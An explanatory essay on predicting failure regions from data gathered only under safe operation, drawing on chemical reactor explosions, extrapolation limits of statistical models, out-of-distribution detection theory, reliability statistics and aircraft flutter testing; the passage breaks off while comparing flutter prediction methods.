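# Predicting Failure Regions from Data Collected Only Under Safe Operation

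## What it means to learn about failure from safe records

Safe-only data are records in which a system stayed within its specification and never failed. Much of what we know about a working aircraft, a chemical plant or a deployed AI model takes this form. The people responsible for such systems want to use the records to predict where failure begins, how likely it is and whether it is near. This is difficult because a model learns from examples, and these records contain no examples of failure.

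Failures are missing from these records because they are expensive and sometimes deadly, so people try to prevent them. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring gradual wear partly because failures are often rare or costly to observe. Operators are supposed to avoid trouble, so their records cluster around the settings that work. Protection systems also step in early. When a relief valve opens or a supervisor presses the stop button, the recording ends about where it would have become informative. In the robotics experiments of *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a human operator stopped failing attempts early, and only 9 to 14% of the frames in those attempts, about two seconds, came after the failure had started.

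Researchers can collect failures on purpose, though nobody would do so with a full-size chemical reactor. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes an earlier project whose robot ran about 2,000 trajectories in roughly two hours to gather enough failures for a classifier.

### A heated pressure vessel

On November 12, 2024, a 2,500-gallon steel reactor exploded at a caramel coloring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the case in *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026). Operators heated sugar syrup in the vessel while a vent valve released steam and carbon dioxide to hold the pressure steady. At the stage where the fatal batch went wrong, the set points were 300°F and 12 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The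 plant's safe operating limits, past which staff should stop troubleshooting and leave, were 355°F and 75 psig. The CSB compared the fatal batch with six others, probably of the same product, and none of the six had passed 300°F or 12.5 psig at that stage.

Those six batches are safe-only data. The conditions in the vessel, written *x*, include temperature, pressure, contents, and whether the vent is open. The failure region is the set of all *x* in which the system fails, here by a runaway reaction that bursts the vessel. The failure boundary is the edge between that region and the safe states. The support is the range of conditions that the records cover, here roughly up to 300°F and 12.5 psig with the vent working.

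Extrapolation can mean predicting for conditions outside the support of the data, or predicting outcomes beyond the largest values observed. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) treats these as separate problems. Predicting the vessel's pressure after the vent is shut is the first kind, because the inputs lie outside the records. Estimating how often an ordinary batch would reach 75 psig is the second kind, because the inputs are familiar but nobody has observed that pressure.

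The last recorded pressures climbed to 237 psig before the vessel burst, more than three times the 75 psig limit, so that limit does not mark the failure boundary. Temperature and pressure alone cannot define the boundary either, because it also depends on whether the vent valve is working. On the day of the failure, the valve stuck shut at 2:39 p.m. and stayed shut for the last 18 minutes before the burst. When the CSB later heated the same ingredients in a sealed laboratory container, the largest heat-releasing reaction began at 243°F, well within the normal operating range for a batch with a working vent. The plant did not record the valve's actual position, so the records lacked the variable that distinguished this batch from an ordinary one.

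The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the standard explanation for why a heated reactor has a sharp edge of this kind: heat production can grow exponentially with temperature, while cooling capacity grows only linearly. At moderate temperatures the cooling keeps up, and a small rise in temperature fades. Past some point, each extra degree adds more heat than the cooling removes, and the temperature keeps rising on its own.

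Safe records can stop just short of the failure boundary without showing that it is near. Before T2 Laboratories, a small Florida company, built its plant for a gasoline additive, one of the owners ran about 110 test batches in a one-liter reactor. They never went above 380°F (193°C), and he never observed an extreme reaction. The plant exploded in December 2007, during its 175th production batch, and four people died. The CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reports that later laboratory testing found a second, far more violent reaction that begins above 390°F (199°C). *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, from the American Chemical Society's pharmaceutical roundtable, quotes a rule of thumb that a process should stay at least 100°C below a known onset temperature. Had the owners known the onset temperature, they could have used this rule to cap the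 process at about 100°C, well below the 190°C or so that T2 routinely reached.

The failure region does not always lie past the largest readings. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2018) describes a process that had produced hundreds of batches without a problem before one overheated to almost 50°C. The operators stopped the feed, let the batch cool to 25°C, which was too cold, and then resumed feeding. By the end of the feed, the available cooling could not control the temperature, and the reactor exploded. Resuming the feed at a low temperature was dangerous because of the order of events, so *x* may have to include some history.

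Flexible statistical models predict poorly outside the support of their training data, and they can assign high confidence to those wrong predictions. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) shows that a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π cannot predict the curve outside that range. In *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, Gu and Easwaran (2019) trained a classifier to tell whether a wall-following robot was turning sharply right, using examples from a small part of the possible sensor readings. Accuracy was almost 100% on the training examples but 66% on the test examples, and the classifier's confidence stayed very high in regions where it had no data. The same problem occurs in gaps within the training range. A network they trained on a sine curve from 0 to 5 and from 10 to 15 failed badly between 5 and 10.

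### Four tasks that go by one name

"Predicting failure" can mean several things, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

In the most literal sense, learning about failure means locating the boundary between safe operation and failure. The output is a critical value or a surface, such as "with the vent shut, the runaway starts at 243°F." The natural score is the signed distance between the predicted boundary and the true one, in degrees or psi. The sign matters because placing the boundary too far out can kill people, while placing it too close wastes capacity. Computing this score requires somebody to find the true boundary, through an experiment or an accident.

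An estimate of the probability of crossing the boundary is a number per batch or per year, preferably with an upper bound. Scoring it means comparing it with how often failures actually happen, which can take a very long time. Suppose fifty batches ran without failure, independently and under the same conditions. If each had a chance *p* of failing, the chance of fifty clean runs is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. Fifty clean batches therefore rule out failure rates above roughly one in seventeen, at 95% confidence, but don't rule out lower rates. An engineer could know the boundary to the degree without knowing how often vent valves stick, and an insurer may know the accident rate for a type of plant without knowing why any of them explode.

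A third meaning of the phrase is warning that the system has left familiar conditions. The output is an alarm or a score for how unusual the current state is, and it does not identify where failure lies. A false alarm is a warning raised while the system is safe, and a missed failure is a failure that came without a warning. Both must be measured, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* counts false alarms as the share of successful attempts in which an alarm went off, so safe records are enough to compute it. Counting missed failures requires records of failures. So does computing the AUROC, a common summary equal to the chance that a random failed run gets a higher alarm score than a random successful one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*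 (2026), which builds a monitor for robots, states that guarantees about detection would need both successful and unsuccessful runs for calibration. An alarm threshold set from safe runs alone can at best limit false alarms.

Timing makes alarms harder to score. In the robot experiments, one monitor raised 29 to 38% of its alarms before the simulator's failure onset, compared with 7 to 21% for a competing monitor. An alarm raised before onset may be a good early warning or a false alarm in a run that happened to fail later, and the evaluator has to decide which.

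False alarms interrupt work, which creates pressure to eliminate them. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, says operators may not reduce these interruptions by weakening a protection function unless they demonstrate that the safety conditions still hold. Safe records alone do not provide that demonstration, because it concerns missed failures.

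The warning worked in Louisville. The operators noticed the abnormal readings in the control room, the reactor's image on their screen turned red at 2:52 p.m., and they recognized that they had never seen such behavior before. But they had no prediction of what would happen once the reactor left safe operation. Such a prediction gives a trajectory, including how high the pressure goes, how fast it rises, and how much gas comes off, and it is scored by its error against what then occurs. The relief system opened at 2:54, the pressure dipped and rose again, and the vessel burst at 2:57. According to the CSB, the relief system would have needed to be four times larger, and the staff would have had about three and a half minutes to get out if they had pulled the fire alarm when the pressure reached its limit. Sizing a relief valve and deciding when to run both depend on predicting what happens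 beyond the boundary of safe operation, and data collected only under safe operation contain no examples of it.

Researchers who validate autonomous systems divide the work somewhat differently. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the failure probability. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, adds reachability analysis (working out which states a system can get to) and monitoring during operation. But searching for failures only works if the analyst can push the system, or a simulator of it, until it fails, which isn't possible with only data from safe operation.

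### Labels and margins

Safe-only records vary greatly in how much information they contain. The least informative records only label each run "safe." Fifty such labels bound the failure rate, as above, but they don't show how far the runs were from the boundary, because the labels would be the same whether the boundary lay one degree above the hottest run or a hundred.

A richer record also measures a margin, a continuous quantity that reaches zero at the failure boundary. Reliability engineers have worked this way for decades. In the notation of Clark and colleagues, *D*(*t*) is the accumulated degradation of a unit at time *t*, and the unit fails when degradation first reaches a preset threshold *D*₀:

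*T* = min{*t* : *D*(*t*) ≥ *D*₀}

The margin is then *D*₀ − *D*(*t*). One example concerns 15 telecommunications lasers. As a laser ages, it needs more current to give the same light, and engineers count a 10% increase as failure. Since the increase is close to linear, they can fit a line to each laser's readings and extend it to 10% to estimate when the laser will fail. Doing this for many units gives a distribution of failure times from data with few failures or none.

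Suppose mineral scale is slowly building up in a reactor's cooling jacket, and someone measures the spare cooling capacity after every batch. It starts at 90 kilowatts and falls by 1.5 each time. After fifty safe batches, 15 kilowatts remain, and a straight line through the readings reaches zero at batch 60. If each batch were only labeled safe or failed, all fifty labels would be "safe" and the decline would not show. The decline may not stay linear, though, because scale could break loose and block the inlet pipe, making batch 51 the last. The engineer can see from the readings how much capacity is left now, but predicting when it will reach zero also requires an assumption about how it will change.

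It needs the right quantity as well, and this is where I think most of the practical difficulty sits.

In Louisville one could have computed the headroom below the pressure limit as 75 psig minus the reading. At the relevant stage it never fell below 62.5 psi in the six comparison batches, and a plot of it would have shown no decline. The runaway occurred when the vessel could no longer shed enough heat, much of which left with the steam through the vent. Pressure headroom did not measure the vessel's ability to shed heat, and the plant had no other measurement of it. The choice of threshold can also mislead. Clark and colleagues warn that different thresholds on the same degradation paths can produce wildly different distributions of failure times.

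The label "safe" depends on what the specification covers. Three of T2's first ten production batches overheated unexpectedly, and the CSB describes batch 5 as a runaway reaction. The company adjusted the recipe between batches and continued production. T2 had completed 174 safe batches before the explosion if the label records only whether the vessel survived. But if it records whether the temperature behaved as planned, the first batch was a failure, and the plant's history was never safe-only data. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organizations that deploy AI to learn from such near misses and not to wait for severe failures. That is sensible, but it requires records detailed enough to identify near misses. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that finer data can be too expensive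 to gather. When records show only success or failure, it recommends carrying the resulting uncertainty into any claim about future reliability.

### What to add to the records

The main views differ on what must be added to safe records to learn about failure, and on whether the records can test what is added. Skeptics hold that safe data cannot locate the failure region without further assumptions because, as Engelke and colleagues put it, there is no information in regions without data. Engineers who test aircraft for flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing, use the equations of physics to extrapolate from safe measurements to the boundary. A more modest approach assumes only general constraints, for instance that more load never makes a structure safer, or that no quantity changes faster than some fixed rate. Extreme value theory, the statistics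 of the largest observations, assumes that the tail of a distribution follows a known family of curves, so that moderately large readings are evidence about larger ones. Others build alarms for states unlike those in the safe records, with a threshold that limits false alarms, instead of trying to locate the boundary. Still others hold that information about failure has to come from elsewhere, whether deliberate tests, simulators or other people's accidents.

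## The case that safe data cannot locate the failure region

The skeptics' argument needs only two systems. Imagine two reactors that nobody has ever taken above 300°F. The margin is spare cooling capacity, in kilowatts. One reactor, the steady one, has 40 kilowatts to spare at every temperature. The other, the cliff reactor, also has 40 kilowatts up to 300°F, but above that its margin at temperature *x* is

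*m*(*x*) = 40 − 200 · exp(−10 / (*x* − 300))

This reaches zero at about 306°F, where the cliff reactor fails. The steady reactor never fails. Every measurement taken so far would be the same for both reactors.

The two reactors produce identical records, so a deterministic learning rule makes the same prediction for both and is wrong about at least one. If a randomized rule predicts a failure below 310°F with probability *q*, it errs with probability *q* on the steady reactor and 1 − *q* on the cliff reactor, so on one of them it errs at least half the time. This holds for any number of records, even if they are noiseless.

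The margin does not start to bend before 300°F, so its curve up to that point shows no sign of the coming failure. The slope, the curvature and every higher derivative of the formula are zero at 300°F, so the two halves of the curve join smoothly. Replacing 200 with another number above 40 can move the failure boundary to any temperature above 300°F.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of two hypotheses by the ratio of the probability of the data under each. That ratio is 1 here, so the odds after a million safe readings equal the odds before the first. The steady reactor may be more plausible, but any such advantage comes from the prior odds rather than the records.

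A quantity is identified when the distribution of the data determines it. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, point out that the average outcome at a point outside the support of the data is not identified, so extrapolation is impossible without additional assumptions. They sort the usual assumptions into three groups: a formula that holds over the whole range; a property that carries over from the observed range, such as monotonicity or a limit on derivatives; and a known mechanism, such as a physical law.

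### What models do past the edge of their data

Any trained model will still return a number for 306°F, but where there are no data, the model's form determines that number.

A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the range of inputs into cells and predicts one constant per cell. An input beyond the data falls into the outermost cell, so the forest returns the value it learned at the edge of the data, as *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains. A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so its predictions are made up of straight pieces. The outermost piece continues forever past the data, so the network cannot follow a curve there, according to *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026). Predictions become straight almost as soon as inputs leave the training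 range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fitted straight lines to networks' predictions outside that range, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks converge to a straight line along any direction from the origin.

In the reactor with mineral scale in its cooling jacket, spare capacity had fallen steadily to 15 kilowatts by batch 50. A forest trained on those readings predicts slightly more than 15 kilowatts for both batch 60 and batch 600, so it never predicts a failure. A ReLU network that has fitted the decline continues it to zero near batch 60. We can tell that the network's prediction is more sensible only because we know that scale tends to keep building up.

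In simulations with 1,000 training points, *Progression* (2024) found that ordinary random forests predicted worst outside the training data. A version that extrapolates linearly did much better, though it fell short on quadratic and cubic curves. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* likewise found that tree-based models did noticeably worse than linear ones outside the training data. Predicting a constant value there did worse in both papers because the true relationships were not flat.

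Linear extrapolation can fail even when the true relationship is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their networks learn a linear relationship everywhere if the training data extend in all directions from the origin. When they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors outside the training data were much larger. Data collected only under safe operation often have similar gaps. If the Louisville plant had recorded the position of its vent valve, the reading would have been nearly the same in every normal batch, and a network would have had no basis for learning what a stuck valve does.

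Networks that take images or text behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight datasets that predictions drift toward a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best single prediction for the training data when the input is ignored. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, so that its fixed terms dominate the output. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network. The drift is reassuring in ordinary classification, where the best single prediction spreads probability across all the classes. But if every training label is "safe," the best single prediction is also "safe," so the network would tend toward that answer on unfamiliar inputs, even unsafe ones.

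Training several networks and checking whether they agree is a common precaution. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) gives some support for it. In its experiment, 100 networks that differed only in their random seed were trained on data at 0 and 1, and they agreed at those points but diverged in between. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because networks of the same form can share the same mistake. Rocha and colleagues report a test in which groups of networks were confidently wrong far from the data.

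### A basin nobody has visited

Many systems can settle into more than one long-run behavior. A neuron, for example, can rest or fire repeatedly. Each behavior is an attractor, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its basin of attraction. Data from safe operation may all come from the basin of normal operation, while failure is an attractor with its own basin.

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model with no built-in knowledge of the system cannot, in general, learn the dynamics in one basin and predict them in the others. Infinitely many systems match the true one perfectly in the observed basins and differ from it by at least some fixed amount elsewhere. The two-reactor argument therefore applies to motion too, since one can change the equations in an unvisited basin without changing any recorded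 trajectory.

They also prove that the error from missing an attractor is proportional to the volume of its basin. One of their error measures is the share of starting states from which the model gets the long-run behavior wrong. If the missed basin fills 30% of the state space and the model is right everywhere else, that error is 30%. But a basin's volume doesn't measure how likely a plant is to enter it. A plant may be far more likely to enter a small basin next to its normal operating point than a large one far away.

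Their main experiments used the Duffing oscillator, which in the setting they chose behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. They trained three widely used methods 50 times each on four trajectories from one valley. The models reproduced that valley but failed on the other. Adding more trajectories from the same valley did not help, but including trajectories from both valleys quickly did. The networks had enough capacity to represent both valleys, since they learned both when trained on both.

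In a more worrying experiment, Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that had already learned both valleys and retrained each 20 times on data from only one. The error in the other valley rose about twentyfold, while the error in the training valley hardly changed. The correct two-valley solution was a saddle point, where the training error is flat but curves downward in some directions, and removing the second valley's data increased the number of directions in which training could move away from it. Anyone who trains a model on simulated failures and then updates it on safe operating logs should check that it still predicts the failures.

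SINDy can give a very different result because it builds equations of motion from a list of candidate terms that the user supplies. If the list contains the right terms, one trajectory from one basin is generally enough to recover the whole system, unless that trajectory lies on a curve so simple that several different equations fit it. When Göring and colleagues left the Duffing system's cubic term off the list, the recovered equations were at best correct locally. All of these results concern systems whose equations stay fixed. Forecasting a collapse while a control setting drifts, which some researchers attempt with reservoir computing, is a different problem.

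### Whether a learner can at least recognize the unfamiliar

A less ambitious goal than locating failure is to flag states that do not belong with the safe records, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether this is possible when the training data contain only familiar cases. They count the task as learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

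If any pair is allowed, the task is not learnable. The trouble comes from overlap. Suppose that ordinary batches and batches with a stuck vent both sometimes read 290°F. Whether an alarm at 290°F is worthwhile depends on how common stuck vents are, and the safe records contain no information about that. Formally, learning requires that the best error on a mixture equal the weighted sum of the best errors on its parts:

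min *R*(mixture) = (1 − *α*) · min *R*(familiar) + *α* · min *R*(unfamiliar)

where *α* is the share of unfamiliar cases. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar cases, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar ones, so the right-hand side is zero. With overlap, no single rule achieves zero on the mixture.

Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even when familiar and unfamiliar states do not overlap. Their result covers classifiers of limited complexity, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend it to classifiers of any complexity. Any finite sample leaves gaps that may contain familiar or unfamiliar states. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no rule can guarantee an expected error below *α*(1 − *α*), where *α* is the fraction of cases that are unfamiliar.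 If that fraction is 10%, the bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

Several conditions make the task learnable again. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of their work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, the task is learnable for standard neural networks exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri give conditions that are closer to engineering practice. If every unfamiliar state lies more than a known distance *τ* from all the familiar ones, a detector can accept whatever is within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar state, and with enough data it will rarely reject a familiar one. The task is also learnable if there are suitable limits on how abruptly the density of cases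 can change. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data often have such properties.

The safe data do not determine the distance *τ*, though. T2's test batches stopped at 380°F, and the violent reaction began above 390°F. All 110 or so batches were consistent with a gap of either 10°F or 20°F. An engineer who assumed 10°F would have been safe, but one who assumed 20°F would have accepted 395°F.

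### What a clean record does bound

Safe records do give an upper limit on the probability of failure under the conditions that produced them, as the fifty clean batches did. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent clean runs, or about 1% after 300.

Clean runs put no limit on the failure rate under conditions outside the record. Suppose that they limit the failure rate under covered conditions to 1%, and that 5% of future runs will take place under uncovered conditions. Those runs could all fail, so the limit on the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Even an unlimited number of clean runs under covered conditions would only lower it to 5%. Beyond a certain point, learning about the uncovered conditions is more useful than adding clean runs under the covered ones.

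Very low failure rates are hard to establish even when conditions never change. Showing at 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years of continuous operation for one machine, or 34 years for ten thousand machines. Similarly, to show at the same confidence that its driverless cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without one. If one fatal crash occurs, it needs about 470 million miles in total. The miles must also come from the same mix of roads and weather that the cars will face, and from software that drives the same way.

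Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), gave the classic statement of this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. At that rate, a test of ten thousand copies would take an average of 114 years to produce its first failure.

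One shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the reliability target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But if they fail together once in ten million hours, perhaps because the teams misread the specification in the same way, a hundred years of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. That result would therefore barely distinguish between the two rates, which differ by a factor of about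 a thousand. Assuming independence is also risky. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

Later writing on software has not overcome this arithmetic limit. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest." IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

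### Why the argument does not rule out prediction

The two-reactor argument shows that predicting failure from safe data requires an assumption, but not that every such assumption is unjustified. If it did, it would also rule out interpolation, which people accept even though the safety margin could dip undetected between readings at 250°F and 251°F. Extrapolation needs a stronger assumption than interpolation because taking more readings under safe operation shrinks the gaps within the region the data cover but adds no data outside it. The evidence for that assumption usually has to come from outside the operating records.

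Such evidence often exists. The cliff reactor's spare cooling stays constant up to 300°F, then falls by 40 kilowatts within about six degrees. A chemist may know of a reaction that would cause this drop, or may have good reason to think the mixture contains none. Otherwise, someone can test for such a reaction by heating a small sample in a sealed container.

We can learn a great deal from safe data if we also have a justified assumption. SINDy recovered the unvisited valley from recordings of the other one because its list contained the right terms. In the test where groups of networks were confidently wrong, Rocha and colleagues found that a model restricted to the right family of rules could determine 56.3% of the distant answers from the training data alone. They also claim that a model generalizes outside its training data only if its structure is equivalent to that of the process that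 generated the data. Predicting failure requires less than that. An operator who wants to run at 310°F needs to know only that the boundary lies beyond 310°F, not the exact law of the reactor, and a justified limit on how fast the margin can fall may be enough to establish that.

Safe data can sometimes refute an assumption. If a list of candidate terms cannot reproduce even the safe trajectories, Göring and colleagues take this as a strong hint that important terms are missing. A good fit is much weaker evidence, because the wrong equations can work well locally. A very long list doesn't help, since many combinations of its terms will fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. Butler and Finelli found the same asymmetry in software, where experiments can show that a model of joint failures is wrong, but never that it is accurate at the failure rates that matter.

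Whether safe data can locate a failure region depends largely on whether the failure grows out of a process already visible in safe operation. Mineral scale reduces cooling a little with every batch, so engineers can check the assumption of steady decline against each new reading before relying on it to predict batch 60. T2's violent reaction began only above the temperatures in the test records. A smooth curve could have fitted every point in those records and still missed the reaction, and the engineer would have needed some chemistry to know to look for it.

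## The case for physical models, tested on aircraft flutter

Flutter is a vibration that draws its energy from the air flowing past a wing or tail. A wing can bend up and down, and it can twist, which changes its lift. At low speeds the air damps both motions, so the wing soon settles after a gust. Above a critical speed, the twisting and bending can synchronize so that the lift pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving. The vibration then grows, often until the structure breaks.

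Designers calculate the flutter speed in advance, but a pilot still has to confirm that the aircraft is safe at every speed it will use. *A Data-driven Approach for Rapid Detection of Aeroelastic Modes* (2024) describes how the pilot holds a steady speed, pulses the ailerons, elevator and rudder, and then returns to a safe speed while analysts on the ground study how the vibrations died away. The analysts use that record and those from slower speeds to decide whether the next speed is safe. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, traces formal testing to Germany in 1935, where the method worked on several aircraft before a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed in 1938. Kehoe considers the most critical moment to be the acceleration from one test point to the next, when engineers can only watch the sensor traces and rely on experience.

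Flutter is a favorable case for prediction because it has a measurable margin. After a pulse, each mode of vibration (a characteristic pattern of motion, such as bending) roughly follows

*y*(*t*) = e^(*βt*) · cos(*ωt*)

where *ω* is its frequency and *β* its growth rate. The growth rate is negative while the vibration dies out and reaches zero at the failure boundary. Engineers usually report the damping ratio, about −*β*/*ω*, which reaches zero at the same speed.

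### Extending the damping curve

Engineers most often forecast flutter by fitting a curve to the damping at the speeds flown so far and extending it to zero, assuming the curve will keep its shape. This worked for a KC-135 with winglets, where damping fell gradually enough for the team to stop in time. It also worked for an F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks. Its oscillation stays limited in that configuration, so the pilot could safely fly to zero damping, and a straight line through the earlier points came close to the speed where damping reached zero. But Kehoe doubts that current techniques would catch a sudden drop between test points, and some aircraft go from stable to unstable within a few knots.

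Damping is also hard to measure close to flutter. *Physics-constrained identification of near-flutter aeroelastic damping from finite records* (Méndez, 2026) simulates a wing section near its flutter boundary. In one record, the size of the vibration changed by only about 1.3% over 60 full oscillations, so a little noise could hide whether it was growing or shrinking. Frequency is much easier to measure, because every cycle adds information about timing.

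A weak pulse can fail to set off flutter. In a 1950s test that Kehoe describes, the crew pulsed the rudder at one speed without incident, but small rockets later set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. The earlier record looked safe although the aircraft had already passed the flutter boundary.

### A margin derived from the equations of motion

In 1964 Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed a margin whose shape follows from physics. They assumed that flutter involves two modes, typically bending and twisting, with growth rates *β*₁ and *β*₂ and frequencies *ω*₁ and *ω*₂. Bennett (1982), in *Application of Zimmerman Flutter-Margin Criterion to a Wind-Tunnel Model*, sets out the derivation. The stability of such a system depends on the roots of

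*λ*⁴ + *A*₃*λ*³ + *A*₂*λ*² + *A*₁*λ* + *A*₀ = 0

These roots are *β*₁ ± i*ω*₁ and *β*₂ ± i*ω*₂, so measured frequencies and growth rates determine the coefficients. Routh's criterion, a standard test of whether every root represents a decaying motion, puts the boundary where *A*₁*A*₂*A*₃ − *A*₁² − *A*₃²*A*₀ falls to zero. Dividing that expression by *A*₃² gives the flutter margin, which in terms of the measured quantities is

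*F* = [*β*₁*β*₂ / (*β*₁ + *β*₂)²] · [(*β*₁ + *β*₂)² + (*ω*₁ + *ω*₂)²] · [(*β*₁ + *β*₂)² + (*ω*₁ − *ω*₂)²]

*F* is positive while both vibrations decay and zero as soon as either growth rate reaches zero.

Damping reaches zero at the same point, so the advantage of *F* lies in its path there. The forces of the air are proportional to dynamic pressure, *q* = ½*ρV*², where *ρ* is the density of the air and *V* the airspeed. If these forces respond almost instantly to the wing's motion and the structure has no damping of its own, then

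*F* = *f*₀ + *f*₁*q* + *f*₂*q*²

Three good test points at one Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) determine this curve, and the forecast is the point where it reaches zero. Damping may stay steady and then drop sharply, but *F* also responds to the two frequencies moving closer together, which often starts earlier. In calculations for a wind-tunnel model at Mach 0.6, Bennett found that the damping curve changed slope and curvature before the wing became unstable between 130 and 155 pounds per square foot (psf). *F* was nearly a straight line from 80 psf onward.

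The forecast is still sensitive to noise. *Stochastic Characterization of Flutter using Historical Wind Tunnel Data* (Heeg, 2007) reanalyzed tests of a model wing that fluttered between 73 and 78 psf. Heeg fitted quadratics to random combinations of the margins computed at each pressure. With data up to 65 psf, only 38.5% of the fits predicted any flutter. The share rose to 90.2% with data up to 70 psf and 99.1% with data up to 75 psf, but the wing had sometimes already fluttered by 75 psf. When Heeg averaged the margins at each pressure before fitting, even the two lowest pressures gave a good forecast. This suggests that noise caused more of the forecast error than the theory did, but test teams rarely have so many repeated measurements before they go faster.

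Noise can also make the predicted flutter boundary too high, so that unsafe conditions appear safe. In *Global Description of Flutter Dynamics via Koopman Theory*, Song and Huang (2025) simulated a panel that flutters at 517.4 on a dimensionless scale and predicted that boundary using data from 450 to 510. With clean data, a straight-line fit to the flutter margin was off by 0.2%. With noisy data, the linear fit gave 537.7 and a quadratic fit gave 541.2, even though the data stopped only 1.4% short of the true value.

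The team must also choose the right pair of modes. *Flutter Margins for Multimode Unstable Couplings* compares ten possible pairs on one structure. Only one pair gave accurate forecasts at every test point, and another never gave the correct speed.

### The flutterometer

*Flutterometer* (Lind and Brenner, 2000) instead starts from a model of the particular aircraft and uses flight data to estimate how wrong that model might be. As *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer* (Lind, 2003) explains, engineers shake the structure on the ground to measure its frequencies and damping, then add computed air forces to get a model of the wing in flight. They allow for errors in the stiffness, the damping, the air forces, the shaking equipment and the sensors. After each test point, the software widens these allowances until the measured vibrations fall within the range the model could produce. A calculation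 called μ-analysis then finds the lowest speed at which any version of the model within the allowances would flutter.

At one test point, accounting for the flight data required allowances of 4% for stiffness, 2% for air forces, 18% for the shaking equipment, and about 70% each for structural damping and the sensors. The original model predicted flutter at 445 knots, and the worst case within the allowances was 405 knots. The small allowances for stiffness and air forces mattered most because the flutter speed depends strongly on both.

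The worst case covers only the errors that the engineers thought to include, because data from safe speeds cannot reveal an error that appears only at higher speeds.

### A wing flown until it broke

Flight tests rarely show which forecast was right, because they usually stop before flutter. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, used a test that continued until flutter occurred. NASA built an 18-inch wing of fiberglass, foam and carbon fiber that weighed 2.66 pounds with its boom. It was designed to flutter at a speed that was safe for the F-15 carrying it. Small patches on the wing shook it at each of 21 test points, at altitudes between 10,000 and 20,000 feet. Flutter destroyed the wing as the F-15 was accelerating from the last completed test point toward the next, at Mach 0.83 and about 460 knots equivalent airspeed (the speed at sea level that would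 produce the same dynamic pressure).

Lind compared the flutterometer with four methods that use only flight data. The first two were damping extrapolation and the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin. The third, the envelope function, tracks how the overall response to an impulse fades, without estimating the damping of each mode. The fourth, the autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) method, fits a statistical model to the wing's response to turbulence and derives another stability margin from it.

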